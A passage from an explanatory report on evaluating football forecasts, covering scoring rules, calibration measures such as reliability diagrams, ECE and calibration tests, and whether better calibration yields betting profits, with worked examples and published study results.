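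Another objection is that the log score depends only on the probability given to what happened. Statisticians call such a score local, and with three or more outcomes the log score is the only local proper score, apart from changes of scale. Constantinou and Fenton regard this as a defect, because it makes the forecasts in matches 3 and 4 tie. Others see it as a virtue. If the forecasts are 50/25/25 and 55/45/0 and the home team wins, 50/25/25 gets the better Brier score, 0.375 against 0.405, although it gave the home win a lower probability. MacKay gives a similar example, calls it rather unfair, and asks how we can presume to score the probabilities of things that did not happen. A local score loses nothing in the long run, because the other probabilities are tested whenever those outcomes occur. If the match 4 forecasts were repeated, the first draw or away win would break the tie.

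Wheatcroft goes further and argues that once the home side has won, we have learned almost nothing about how likely the other two results were. This is too strong if neither forecast is right. Suppose that half of the matches are truly 70/20/10 and the other half 30/25/45, and we don't know which kind a given match is. Before the match, our best estimate is 50/22.5/27.5. After a home win, the match is more likely to be of the first kind, and the estimate becomes 58/21.5/20.5. In match 4, this would change which forecast we think is closer to the truth, from β to α. So Constantinou and Fenton's intuition that a home win favours α has some basis, although it depends on what we know about football matches in general and can't be inferred from the two forecasts alone.

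The remaining objection to the log score is that it doesn't reward near misses, which do less harm for some purposes. In a league-table simulation, moving five percentage points of probability from a home win to an away win lowers the home side's expected total by 0.15 points, and moving them to a draw lowers it by 0.10. The squared errors are in a ratio of 2.25 to 1. The RPS penalizes the same two mistakes in a ratio of 2 to 1, while the Brier score penalizes them equally. The RPS is therefore a sensible summary for someone who cares about points, though by Wheatcroft's reasoning about the bet, that person would do better to score the forecast of points directly.

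### Does the choice change who wins?

The Soccer Prediction Challenges are the most visible contests to use the RPS, but their published results don't allow a check. For 2017, Dubitzky and colleagues give each entry's RPS and accuracy:

| Entry | RPS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers (out of competition) | 0.2054 | 51.9% |
| Team OH | 0.2063 | 52.4% |
| Team ACC | 0.2083 | 51.5% |
| Team FK | 0.2087 | 53.9% |
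| Base rates of each league | 0.2255 | 45.1% |
| Team EB | 0.2258 | 48.5% |

Team FK had the most correct picks, 111 against the organizers' 107, but only the fourth-best RPS. Team EB had more correct picks than the league base rates but a slightly worse RPS. Accuracy and the RPS therefore rank some forecasts differently, but the table has no log or Brier scores to compare with the RPS.

The 2023 Challenge scored probability forecasts for 714 matches by RPS alone. Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky (2024), in *A data- and knowledge-driven framework for developing machine learning models*, report that average bookmakers' odds ranked first of 28 with an RPS of 0.2063. The organizers' best model, a neural network, came fourth with 0.2113. They had trained it to minimize the RPS, so the choice of score influenced the forecasts as well as the ranking. Their ordinal forests, a method designed for ordered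 outcomes, finished 13th and 19th. The organizers had expected better, and suspect that the way they ordered the possible scorelines was the cause.

Studies that report several scores are more useful. Clegg, Song and Cartlidge (2026), in *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, cite both sides of the dispute and report accuracy, RPS and log score. They tested models that update during a match against prices on Betfair Exchange, where bettors trade with one another. Several of the models took their starting probabilities from Betfair's prices at kick-off. Here are four of those and Betfair itself, on forecasts made before 280 Premier League matches:

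| Forecaster | RPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull (waiting time between goals) | 0.2008 | 0.9747 |
| Birth process (updates scoring rates after goals) | 0.2011 | 0.9740 |
| Poisson | 0.2011 | 0.9744 |
| Betfair | 0.2012 | 0.9755 |
| Cox process (rates depend on score and red cards) | 0.2017 | 0.9753 |

The Weibull model has the best RPS but only the third-best log score. The differences are tiny, and Clegg and colleagues attribute the models' small leads over Betfair to sampling variation. They also scored forecasts at every minute of the matches, 27,710 in all. On these forecasts, the RPS and the log score rank all eleven forecasters in the same order, with Betfair first.

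Shelopugin and Sirotkin found similar results in a far larger test, on 311,152 club matches. They turned expected goals into probabilities with a Markov model in which each side's scoring rate depends on the current score. The last column of the table is the squared error on the draw, which is the Brier score minus twice the RPS.

| Model | Log loss | Brier score | RPS | Draw error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
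| Elo | 0.59111 | 0.60611 | 0.20722 | 0.19167 |
| Independent Poisson | 0.58390 | 0.59762 | 0.20363 | 0.19037 |
| Dixon–Coles | 0.58363 | 0.59730 | 0.20357 | 0.19016 |
| Markov | 0.58357 | 0.59725 | 0.20356 | 0.19012 |
| Adapted Glicko | 0.58365 | 0.59699 | 0.20351 | 0.18998 |
| Average of Glicko and Markov | 0.58027 | 0.59319 | 0.20168 | 0.18982 |

Averaging the Glicko and Markov forecasts gives the best result on all three scores, and Elo gives the worst. Among the single models, Markov is best on log loss and Glicko is best on the Brier score and RPS, but the log-loss difference between them could easily be due to chance.

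For the log loss in this table, Shelopugin and Sirotkin treat the home win, the draw and the away win as three yes-or-no events and average the three log scores. After a home win, A's forecast of 45/28/27 would get 0.481 by this method and 0.799 by the ordinary log score used elsewhere in this report. Their 0.58 is therefore on a different scale from the 0.97 of Clegg and colleagues.

Two measures can also rank different models first because one of the measures isn't proper. In *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024* (2024), a type of random forest has the best "multinomial likelihood" and a combination of several models has the best RPS. The combination's likelihood is 0.3994. If that were a geometric mean, it would correspond to a log score of 0.918, much better than Betfair's 0.9755 in the Premier League, although their RPS values are almost equal. It is more likely to be the arithmetic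 mean of the probabilities given to the actual results. That is the linear score, which isn't proper because it rewards exaggerated probabilities, so the disagreement is weak evidence about the RPS.

Most recent papers report more than one score. The studies by Clegg and by Shelopugin and their colleagues do this, and Ding, Guo and Xu gave both Brier and log scores for their four language models at the 2026 World Cup. Shianifar and Faiud recommend the same two scores for future tournament studies and don't mention the RPS in that recommendation.

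On this evidence, the choice of score rarely matters when models differ clearly, but often does when they are nearly level. It can also change how large an improvement looks. The Dixon–Coles correction is mainly meant to fix the probability of low-scoring draws. In Shelopugin and Sirotkin's test, it lowers the independent Poisson model's Brier score by 0.00032, and about two thirds of that gain is in the draw error, which the RPS leaves out. The RPS therefore improves by only half as much as the Brier score in relative terms, so a researcher who looked only at the RPS would underestimate the benefit of the correction.

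## How calibration is measured with three outcomes

A proper score combines calibration with the ability to tell matches apart. To check calibration alone, we have to compare the stated probabilities with how often the outcomes happened, for example by checking whether outcomes given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. This comparison is easy to define for a yes-or-no event. A football forecast has three probabilities, which can be compared with the results in more than one way, and a forecaster can pass one comparison while failing another.

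### Three definitions of calibration

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, distinguish three definitions. For football they are:

- Top-pick calibration: among matches in which the top pick has a probability of, say, 50%, the top pick happens 50% of the time.
- Per-outcome calibration: among matches in which the home win has a probability of 50%, the home side wins 50% of the time. The same must hold at every other probability, and separately for draws and away wins.
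- Full calibration: among matches with the same three probabilities, say 45/28/27, 45% end in a home win, 28% in a draw and 27% in an away win.

The names for these types of calibration vary between papers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) uses "top-label" for calibration of the most likely outcome and "marginal" for calibration of each outcome separately. In *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019), Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah use "strong" for calibration of all three probabilities together.

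Like the single confidence numbers at the World Cup, top-pick calibration doesn't check the other two probabilities. A forecaster who gives the three outcomes 45%, 28% and 27% would pass even if they happened 45%, 15% and 40% of the time. The choice of definition can also change which method looks better. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* cites work in which one recalibration method beat another on the top pick but lost to it when each outcome was checked separately.

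Forecasts that are calibrated for each outcome are usually, but not always, calibrated for the top pick. A 40% home win is the top pick in a 40/32/28 forecast but not in a 40/15/45 one. If the two forecasts are equally common, and home sides win 35% of matches in the first case and 45% in the second, the home-win probability is right on average but too high whenever it is the top pick. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 cases in which every outcome is calibrated, but only 7 of the 20 top picks at 40% come true.

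Full calibration guarantees the other two. The reverse is not true, even when a forecaster meets both of the weaker standards.

### Six forecasts that are all wrong

Suppose a forecaster issues only six different forecasts, each for one sixth of the matches:

| Forecast | What actually happens |
|---|---|
| 50/22/28 | 60/12/28 |
| 50/27/23 | 40/37/23 |
| 45/32/23 | 55/22/23 |
| 40/32/28 | 30/42/28 |
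| 40/27/33 | 50/17/33 |
| 45/22/33 | 35/32/33 |

Every forecast is wrong by ten percentage points on the home win and by ten points in the opposite direction on the draw. Even so, the home-win probabilities are calibrated when checked alone. The forecaster gives the home win 50% in the first two rows, where home sides win 60% and 40% of the time, an average of 50%. The 45% and 40% forecasts also match the average results. The draw probabilities are calibrated in the same way. For example, draws forecast at 22% happen 12% of the time in one row and 32% in another. The away-win probabilities are correct in every row. The home win is the top pick in all six rows, so the top pick is calibrated too.

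The errors still make each forecast's expected Brier score 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 worse than that of the true probabilities, which is about the margin by which forecaster A beats someone who gives each outcome one third. If we split the score separately for each outcome, as in the earlier section, all three reliability terms are zero and the loss looks like a lack of resolution.

A season simulation would also give a team 3.8 points too few if its 19 home matches all had forecasts from the first, third and fifth rows.

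The example is contrived. There is no apparent reason in football for a model's errors to alternate so neatly between neighbouring forecasts, and an ordinary fault, such as underestimating the chance of a draw, shows up in the per-outcome check. Per-outcome calibration is therefore a reasonable working standard. Full calibration is also very hard to check directly, because real forecasts rarely repeat. Foulley's Champions League study, discussed below, had 377 different forecasts for 384 matches.

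### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots how often an outcome happened against its forecast probability. In a diagram for home wins, each point represents a group of matches with similar home-win probabilities. The horizontal axis shows the group's average forecast, and the vertical axis shows the share of those matches that the home side won. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that home sides won less often than forecast. Draws and away wins each need their own diagram.

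Robberechts and colleagues used 2,227 matches to test four models that update their forecasts during play, and drew separate calibration curves for wins, draws and losses. A random forest did well on wins and losses, but its draw probabilities were poorly calibrated late in the match. Two models based on logistic regression were poorly calibrated for all three outcomes. Only the fourth model, which forecast the remaining goals, was well calibrated for all three.

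Choosing the groups is the difficult step, because most forecasts are unique and a single match can only give a frequency of 0% or 100%. There are three common ways to choose them.

Equal-width groups cover ranges of the same size, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. They are easy to read, but some hold far more matches than others. Draw forecasts fall mostly between 20% and 30%, so one or two groups hold nearly all the matches and the rest hold few or none. Some plots place each point at the middle of its range, which can mislead. If the forecasts in the 40–50% group average 42% and home sides win 42% of those matches, a point at 45% looks like an error of three percentage points.

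Equal-count groups each hold the same number of matches, so the points are about equally trustworthy. But the groups' probability ranges differ in width, and a group at either end may combine quite different forecasts.

Isotonic grouping lets the results set the boundaries, on the assumption that a higher forecast should never go with a lower frequency. Start with every match in its own group, in order of forecast. Whenever a group has a lower frequency than the one before it, merge the two and use their joint frequency. Continue until the frequencies never fall. Here are six matches:

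| Home-win forecast | 30% | 35% | 42% | 48% | 55% | 61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home side won | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After first merger | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After second merger | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The matches between 35% and 48% end up in one group with a frequency of one third. The method doesn't require choosing the number of groups, but with so few matches it overfits to chance results, assigning a frequency of 0% to a 30% forecast and 100% to a 55% forecast.

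Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, argue for isotonic grouping because the alternatives are unstable. Their example is rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016. The same forecasts produced three very different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups, and the diagram with 10 had a sharp spike at about 25% that isotonic grouping removed. For another set of forecasts from the same summer, isotonic grouping produced only a few distinct levels. Rain followed 12.5% of the time when the forecast was between 17% and 38%, and 48.1% of the time when it was between 40% and 81%.

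Diniz and colleagues avoided groups by fitting a smooth curve through the 0s and 1s of their 1,710 Brazilian matches, and they drew a 95% band around it. The curve still depends on the amount of smoothing, which they chose by testing different amounts on held-out data.

### The expected calibration error

The ECE, introduced earlier, turns a reliability diagram into one number. If group g contains n_g of the n matches,

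ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |share that happened in g − average forecast in g|

Published calibration errors are hard to compare because the definition of calibration determines which probabilities go into the groups. Forecaster B says 80/12/8 for matches that end 45/28/27. B's top-pick ECE is 0.35. The ECEs for the home win, the draw and the away win are 0.35, 0.16 and 0.19, which average 0.23. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines the error for several outcomes as the sum of the gaps, which gives 0.70. The forecaster with the six wrong forecasts has a top-pick ECE and a per-outcome ECE of zero, but an error of 0.20 if we group by the whole forecast and sum the gaps.

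The 100-match example showed that a lower ECE doesn't mean better forecasts. Clegg and colleagues found the same with real matches when they started one of their in-match models from betting prices instead of past scores. The model's ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.022, but its forecasts improved overall because its resolution improved by 0.0022 while its reliability worsened by only 0.0003.

### How many matches it takes

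Suppose 100 matches each have a correct forecast of 30% for some outcome. The formula used earlier for hit rates gives the observed share a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/100) = 4.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, on either side of 30%. If the outcome happens in 38 matches, we can't rule out that 30% was correct.

To narrow the interval to 3 points either way, we need

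n = 1.96² × 0.21 / 0.03² ≈ 900 matches

in that one group. The table gives the interval for other group sizes. Its last column is the average gap between forecast and frequency that luck alone produces, which is about 0.8 times the standard error.

| Matches in the group | 95% interval at 30% | Average gap for a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | ±14.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 100 | ±9.0 points | 3.7 points |
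| 380 | ±4.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 900 | ±3.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 8,100 | ±1.0 point | 0.4 points |

If we divide a Premier League season into ten equal-count groups, each contains only 38 matches, so with one season we can detect only large errors in any part of the range. Getting 900 matches in each group would take almost 24 seasons, and by then home advantage, and probably the model, would have changed.

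The earlier check, which compares the sum of the draw probabilities with the number of draws, needs fewer matches. If a model's draw probabilities average 24% and the true rate is 26%, the gap reaches twice its standard error after about 1,900 matches, or five seasons. This is the least demanding calibration test, but it misses errors that cancel out across matches.

Forecasts made during the same match add less information than an equal number from different matches. Clegg and colleagues have 27,710 forecasts, but from only 280 matches. The forecasts at minutes 60 and 61 are for the same result, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too.

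### Why a perfect forecaster has an ECE above zero

The ECE uses the absolute gap in each group, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. With groups of 38 matches, a forecaster whose probabilities are all correct will still have an average gap of 5.9 points in a group at 30%, 6.5 points at 50% and 3.9 points at 10%. Over a season divided into ten groups, that comes to an ECE of about 0.06, so an ECE of that size after one season is not evidence of miscalibration.

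Chance alone produces more calibration error in a tournament because it has few matches. Ding, Guo and Xu's four language models had top-pick calibration errors of 0.068 to 0.116 over the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with similar probabilities would have an average error of about 0.08 with five equal-count groups and about 0.12 with ten, so the differences in calibration error between the four models are mostly noise. Schröder and colleagues split the same 104 matches into five equal-count groups per outcome, and their intervals are very wide because the sample is so small.

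Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias for image classifiers. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 cases and 15 equal-width groups, and measured large calibration errors throughout. The bias is worst for the best-calibrated models. Because researchers use the ECE to choose among recalibration methods, the bias can lead them to choose a worse one. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the best method for three of ten networks, while choosing by a less biased version they propose gave it for seven.

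Wide groups can make the measured calibration error too low. If home sides win 46% of the matches with a forecast of 42%, and 44% of those with a forecast of 48%, a group with equal numbers of both has an average forecast and a frequency of 45%, so the errors cancel out. Using more groups hides less error but adds noise, and the best number of groups grows with the number of matches. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive the number that minimizes their upper bound on the bias, for both equal-width and equal-count groups. In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-count groups were more accurate than equal-width groups.

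We can also subtract the part of the squared gap that is due to chance. If an outcome occurred in a share f of a group's n matches, chance adds about f(1 − f)/(n − 1) to the squared gap. Suppose an outcome with a forecast of 30% happens in 40% of 38 matches. The squared gap is 0.0100, of which chance accounts for about 0.0065. That leaves 0.0035, so the best estimate of the error is about 6 percentage points instead of 10. In some groups the result will be negative, which means there is no sign of miscalibration in the data.

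Berta and colleagues measure calibration without groups. They estimate how much a proper score would improve if we corrected the forecasts as well as possible, which is how the earlier section defines reliability. They fit the correction on one part of the data and test it on another, so a correction that only fits luck does not count as an improvement. The estimate is too low on average instead of too high, and it covers all three probabilities at once. On test problems with a known error, it was the most accurate of five methods for more than two outcomes. Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator is unbiased in every case, so in practice we have to choose which direction of bias we prefer.

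### Slope and intercept

Logistic regression uses all the matches at once and describes the miscalibration with two numbers. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which are 0 for a probability of 50%, 0.85 for 70% and 2.20 for 90%. For each outcome, fit

log-odds of what happens = intercept + slope × log-odds of the forecast

Perfect calibration means an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0, a forecast of 90% corresponds to a frequency of 85%, and one of 30% to a frequency of 34%. One of the in-match models that Clegg and colleagues tested had a slope of 0.68. With that slope and an intercept of 0, a forecast of 80% would correspond to a frequency of 72%. A slope above 1 means the forecasts are too cautious. In Serie A, for example, Pitcan found a home-win slope of 1.103 for the betting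 market, compared with 0.995 for a goals model.

The intercept shifts all the forecasts up or down. A negative intercept means the outcome happens less often than forecast, at least near 50%, where the forecast's log-odds are close to zero and the slope has little effect. Far from 50%, the intercept and slope have to be read together.

The regression is less noisy than a diagram because it estimates only two numbers, and it comes with standard errors. But it assumes that a slope and an intercept can describe the errors, so it will fit poorly if a model is well calibrated at 30% and 70% but not at 50%.

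### A test on 384 Champions League matches

Foulley applied most of these tools to forecasts of the 96 group-stage games in each of four Champions League seasons, 2017 to 2020. One set of forecasts comes from a Poisson model with a home effect and the teams' Elo ratings, fitted to the three seasons before the one being forecast. The other comes from the average odds of 10 to 12 bookmakers, with the margin removed by proportional division.

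According to Foulley's slides for a talk, *Verifying probability forecasts of categorical outcomes* (2021), the odds were better overall than the model, with a Brier score of 0.512 against 0.540. The baseline, which gives every match the same probabilities, scored 0.654.

The simplest check compares the average forecast for each outcome with how often that outcome occurred. The averages below are calculated from Foulley's table of mean forecasts, with one entry corrected because it was a point too high to fit the others.

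| | Happened | Model's average | Odds' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 43.5% | 48.4% | 47.1% |
| Draw | 25.0% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Away win | 31.5% | 30.8% | 31.2% |

The model expected 186 home wins and there were 167. The standard deviation from chance alone is about 8.6, so the shortfall is a little over two standard deviations. The bookmakers also overestimated home wins, by nearly as much. A likely reason is that earlier seasons had more home wins. Foulley's example of the constant baseline is 48% home wins, 20% draws and 32% away wins, which is very close to the model's averages. The model overestimated home wins and was about right on away wins, so it gave draws too little probability.

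The regressions for the Poisson model gave these results, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | −0.26 (0.12) | 1.11 (0.13) |
| Draw | 0.15 (0.47) | 0.93 (0.35) |
| Away win | 0.08 (0.15) | 1.05 (0.13) |

For home wins, the regression's slope and intercept convert a forecast of 30% into a frequency of 23%, 50% into 44% and 70% into 66%, while 90% stays at 90%. For away wins, both are close to ideal. For draws, they convert the model's average forecast of 21% into 25%, although neither is anywhere near significantly different from its ideal value. Their standard errors are very large because the draw forecasts lie so close together that the regression can't separate a wrong slope from a wrong intercept.

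Based on those standard errors, we would need about 2,500 matches like these to estimate the home-win slope to within 0.1 either way, and about 17,700, or 46 Premier League seasons, to do the same for the draw slope.

The lack of spread also limits how good a draw forecast can be. Foulley's skill scores use the outcome's actual frequency as the baseline. For home wins, the skill score was 24.8% for the model and 29.5% for the odds, and scores for away wins were in a similar range of 20% to 30%. For draws, the scores were only 1.4% for the model and 3.0% for the odds. Both the model and the odds gave a randomly chosen draw a higher draw probability than a randomly chosen match that wasn't a draw 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The equivalent figures for home and away wins were about 80%.

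### How far the grouping changes the answer

Foulley split each squared-error score into reliability, where lower is better, and resolution, where higher is better. The split uses fixed intervals (ten for home wins, five for draws, eight for away wins), equal-count groups or isotonic groups.

| | Reliability: intervals | Reliability: equal-count | Reliability: isotonic | Resolution: intervals | Resolution: equal-count | Resolution: isotonic |
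|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win, model | 0.0035 | 0.0030 | 0.0116 | 0.0644 | 0.0639 | 0.0725 |
| Home win, odds | 0.0041 | 0.0048 | 0.0122 | 0.0766 | 0.0774 | 0.0847 |
| Draw, model | 0.0010 | 0.0031 | 0.0099 | 0.0036 | 0.0058 | 0.0125 |
| Draw, odds | 0.0011 | 0.0005 | 0.0048 | 0.0066 | 0.0060 | 0.0092 |
| Away win, model | 0.0047 | 0.0029 | 0.0078 | 0.0505 | 0.0487 | 0.0537 |

The score doesn't depend on the grouping, so a grouping method that raises the reliability term must raise the resolution by the same amount. The square root of the reliability gives a typical error in probability. For the model's home wins, this error is about 6 percentage points with intervals and 11 with isotonic groups. For its draws, it ranges from 3 to 10 points depending on the grouping method, with the same forecasts and results.

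The isotonic figures are the highest in every row because the method chooses its groups to fit the results and then measures the error on those same results. With 384 matches, much of what it fits is luck. The method also affects which forecaster appears better calibrated. With intervals, the model's draw forecasts are marginally better calibrated than the odds, but with equal-count groups, the odds have a reliability term one sixth the size of the model's.

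Chance alone would give a perfect forecaster a home-win reliability of 0.004 to 0.005 in ten groups of 38, depending on the exact formula. The model's 0.0030 is below that, even though its probabilities added up to too many home wins. The noise in ten groups can hide an average error of five percentage points that a single comparison of totals can detect.

### What bands and tests add

A consistency band shows how far luck could move the points on a reliability diagram. To compute it, one assumes that every forecast is exactly right, simulates the results many times with those probabilities, and redraws the diagram each time. The band around the diagonal covers the middle 90% or 95% of the simulated points. A confidence band surrounds the observed curve instead and indicates where the true frequencies might lie. Dimitriadis and colleagues provide both for isotonic diagrams. *Evaluating Probabilistic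 Classifiers* (2023), a later paper with the same main title, uses consistency bands by default because they show whether chance could explain the deviations, which is the first thing most readers want to know.

A single point outside the band is weak evidence of miscalibration. If ten groups each have a 5% chance of falling outside, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 40% chance of at least one point outside. The usual bands also assume that matches are independent, so they can't be applied directly to forecasts made minute by minute.

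A test replaces the visual judgement with a p-value, the probability of a deviation at least this large if the forecasts were calibrated. Foulley ran several on the Poisson model:

| Test | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope and intercept together | 0.061 | 0.135 | 0.870 |
| Brier score against its expected value | 0.309 | 0.045 | 0.975 |
| Log score, by groups | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

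Only one of the nine p-values is below 0.05, which is unremarkable for nine tests. But the three tests measure different things. The Brier test compares the actual score with the score the forecaster should expect if the probabilities are right. If a model overestimates an outcome, its score is better than expected where its forecasts are below 50% and worse than expected where they are above. The model's home-win forecasts lie on both sides of 50%, so the two effects largely cancelled and the test gave a p-value of 0.309. Draw forecasts are all well below 50%, so the effects added up. It is better to test directly for a suspected fault, such as too few draws.

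Diniz and colleagues checked calibration by grouping forecasts by team instead of by probability. They added up each team's chances of winning, home and away, and compared the sums with its wins. They report that one of their five models failed (p = 0.001) and that the others passed, including one with a poor calibration curve. But the reported p-values don't match the stated reference distribution, a chi-square with 40 degrees of freedom. Under that distribution, all five models would fail. Checking by team is still useful, because a model can be calibrated at every probability and yet overrate the same clubs all season.

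These tests treat the outcomes one at a time, so none would detect the problem with the six forecasts that were all wrong. Widmann and colleagues developed tests for full calibration. They code each outcome as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then subtract its forecast probability to get an error. For every pair of matches, they multiply the two errors for each outcome and add the three products. They then average these sums over all pairs, giving more weight to pairs with similar forecasts. If the forecaster is fully calibrated, the errors in matches with similar forecasts are unrelated and the average is close to zero. If the forecaster always underestimates the home side when forecasting 50/22/28, the errors in two matches with that forecast tend to be in the same direction and the average is positive.

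For the six wrong forecasts, the average over pairs with identical forecasts would be 0.02, and it would reach twice its standard error after about 160 matches. So few matches are enough because only six different forecasts occur, which makes identical pairs common. With 377 different forecasts in 384 matches, the test has to rely on pairs with similar forecasts, and its power depends on how similar two forecasts must be to count as a pair.

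## Does better calibration earn a bettor more?

In theory, a calibrated forecaster should earn more than an overconfident one. At the example odds, forecaster A makes 5.3% per bet and forecaster B loses 10%. But A and B are invented, and A knows the true probabilities. Researchers who tested this with real models and odds got conflicting results.

### A basketball experiment

The best-known evidence in favour comes from Walsh and Joshi (2024), in *Machine learning for sports betting*. They trained models on several seasons of the NBA, the North American basketball league, and then placed simulated bets on a single season at published odds. They selected models in two ways, by accuracy and by calibration:

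| Models selected by | Average return | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | +34.69% | +36.93% |
| Accuracy | −35.17% | +5.56% |

One study concludes that bettors should choose their models by calibration rather than accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (2024) reports that study's result as 69.86% higher returns, but 69.86 is the difference in percentage points between the average returns of models chosen each way.

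Accuracy may be a poor guide for bettors, because a model can be accurate by picking favourites whose odds are too short to be profitable. Zimmermann (2017), in *Wages of wins*, found that high accuracy doesn't automatically bring high payouts in basketball and American football, because it matters which matches a model gets right. For example, a bettor who is right 70% of the time at odds of 1.30 loses 9% of the money staked, while one who is right 45% of the time at 2.40 gains 8%.

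The size of the returns is harder to believe. If all the bets were at 1.91, a typical price for either side of an even game, the bettor would break even by winning 52.4% of them. A return of +34.69% would require winning 70.5%. A return of −35.17% would mean winning only 33.9%, so backing the opposite team each time would have gained about 26%. NBA odds are very unlikely to be that far off. In *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, Hubáček and Šír (2020) found that bookmakers' probabilities agreed closely with NBA results.

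Luck is probably part of the explanation. With equal stakes at odds of 1.91, the standard error of the return is about 17 percentage points over 30 bets, so a 35% gain or loss is only about two standard errors from zero. Over a full regular season of 1,230 games, the standard error would be only about 2.7 points, and luck alone could not produce a gain or loss that large. If most of the money goes on a few games, though, a long series of bets can be as noisy as a short one. The return also depends on whether it is measured against the starting bankroll or the total staked. A bettor who stakes 1% of the starting bankroll on each of 700 games and earns 5% per bet gains 35% on the bankroll but only 5% on the money staked.

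The average return of the models selected by calibration was also close to the best return among them, which suggests that they made many of the same bets. If so, one lucky run would have raised all their returns, and together they would be little more than a single trial. Walsh and Joshi (2025) have since published a *Corrigendum* to the paper, so anyone quoting the figures should check them against it.

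Even if the result holds for basketball, it may not carry over to football. A basketball game can't end in a draw, so the probability of a home win also gives the probability of an away win, and one calibration check covers the whole forecast. A football model can pass separate checks on all three outcomes and still give the wrong probabilities in every match, as the six forecasts in the previous section did.

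The comparison also covers only two criteria for choosing a model, calibration and accuracy, and accuracy is a weak baseline. A bettor could instead choose by log score, since choosing by calibration alone could favour a model that gives every match roughly the base rates.

### How a worse model can make money

Hubáček and Šír argue that a model can be worse than the market by every score and still make a profit. A bookmaker has to set a price for every outcome, while the bettor can choose which prices to accept. The bettor therefore only needs to know whether a price is too high or too low, which doesn't require a better estimate of the probability than the bookmaker's.

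In one of their examples, an outcome has a true probability of 60%, the bookmaker offers odds of 2.00, and the bettor's model gives it 90%. The bookmaker's implied probability of 50% is wrong by ten percentage points and the model's by thirty. But the model correctly puts the probability above 50%, so a bet earns an average profit of 20%, although the bettor expected 80%.

Whether this happens regularly depends on how the model's errors relate to the market's. Suppose that the true probabilities are 45/27/28 in every match and that the bookmaker charges no margin. The market overstates the home side's chances by three points in half of the matches and understates them by three in the other half. The model makes errors of six points in the same way. The bettor places equal stakes on whichever outcome the model rates higher than the market does:

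| Market | Model | Bet | True expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48/27/25 | 51/27/22 | Home win | −6.3% |
| 48/27/25 | 39/27/34 | Away win | +12.0% |
| 42/27/31 | 51/27/22 | Home win | +7.1% |
| 42/27/31 | 39/27/34 | Away win | −9.7% |

The model's errors are always twice as large as the market's, so they add 0.0072 to its expected Brier score, four times the 0.0018 that the market's errors add. Its RPS and log score are worse too. The model is also less well calibrated than the market, since the home side wins 45% of matches both when the model gives it a 51% chance and when it gives it a 39% chance.

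The return depends on how often each row of the table occurs:

| Model's errors | No margin | 5% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the same direction as the market's | −8.0% | −12.3% |
| Unrelated to the market's | +0.8% | −4.0% |
| Always in the opposite direction | +9.6% | +4.4% |

The model has the same calibration and expected scores in all three cases, so we need the prices as well as its forecasts and the results to tell whether it will make money.

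This seems to contradict the earlier finding that a gambler can expect to make money only with a better log score than the bookmaker. Hubáček and Šír derive the same relationship for a bettor who divides the whole bankroll among the outcomes according to the forecast. It need not hold for one who places small, equal stakes on selected outcomes.

The model's poor calibration does become costly when the bettor uses it to set the stakes. Suppose the errors are always in opposite directions. When the market gives the away win a 25% chance and the model gives it 34%, the bettor appears to have an advantage of nine points, but the true advantage is three. The Kelly formula then gives a stake of 12% of the bankroll instead of the correct 4%. For bets on the home side, it gives 15.5% instead of 5.2%. At these stakes the bankroll shrinks by about 0.6% per bet, although every bet is favourable. Staking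 half of what the formula gives makes the bankroll grow by about 0.2% per bet.

### Training a model to disagree with the market

A model built from the same information as the odds will tend to make the same mistakes as the market. Hubáček and Šír therefore change what the model learns to minimize. Ordinary training minimizes the squared gap between the model's probability t and the result r, coded as 1 or 0. They subtract a reward for differing from the market's probability m:

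(t − r)² − γ × (t − m)²

The constant γ sets the size of the reward. The method, called decorrelation, deliberately gives up some calibration. If the true probability is 45%, the market's is 48% and γ is 0.4, the formula's expected value is lowest at a forecast of t = 43%, so a forecaster who knew the true probability would exaggerate the disagreement with the market. At γ = 1 the t² terms cancel, and the formula pushes every forecast towards 0% or 100%.

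In an initial simulation with no bookmaker margin, the return on equal stakes fell from +3.14% to −5.46% when the correlation between the model's probabilities and the bookmaker's rose from 0.85 to 0.95, although the model's accuracy stayed at about 70%.

They then trained a neural network on NBA player statistics and bet on 9,093 games from 2006 to 2014, always training on earlier seasons. They staked the money either equally or as a portfolio, which spreads it across games to get the highest expected profit relative to its standard deviation. These are the results for the version of the network that didn't use the odds as an input:

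| γ | Accuracy | Return, equal stakes | Return, portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.62% | −5.12% | +0.38% |
| 0.2 | 67.47% | −3.31% | +1.05% |
| 0.4 | 67.15% | −1.73% | +1.74% |
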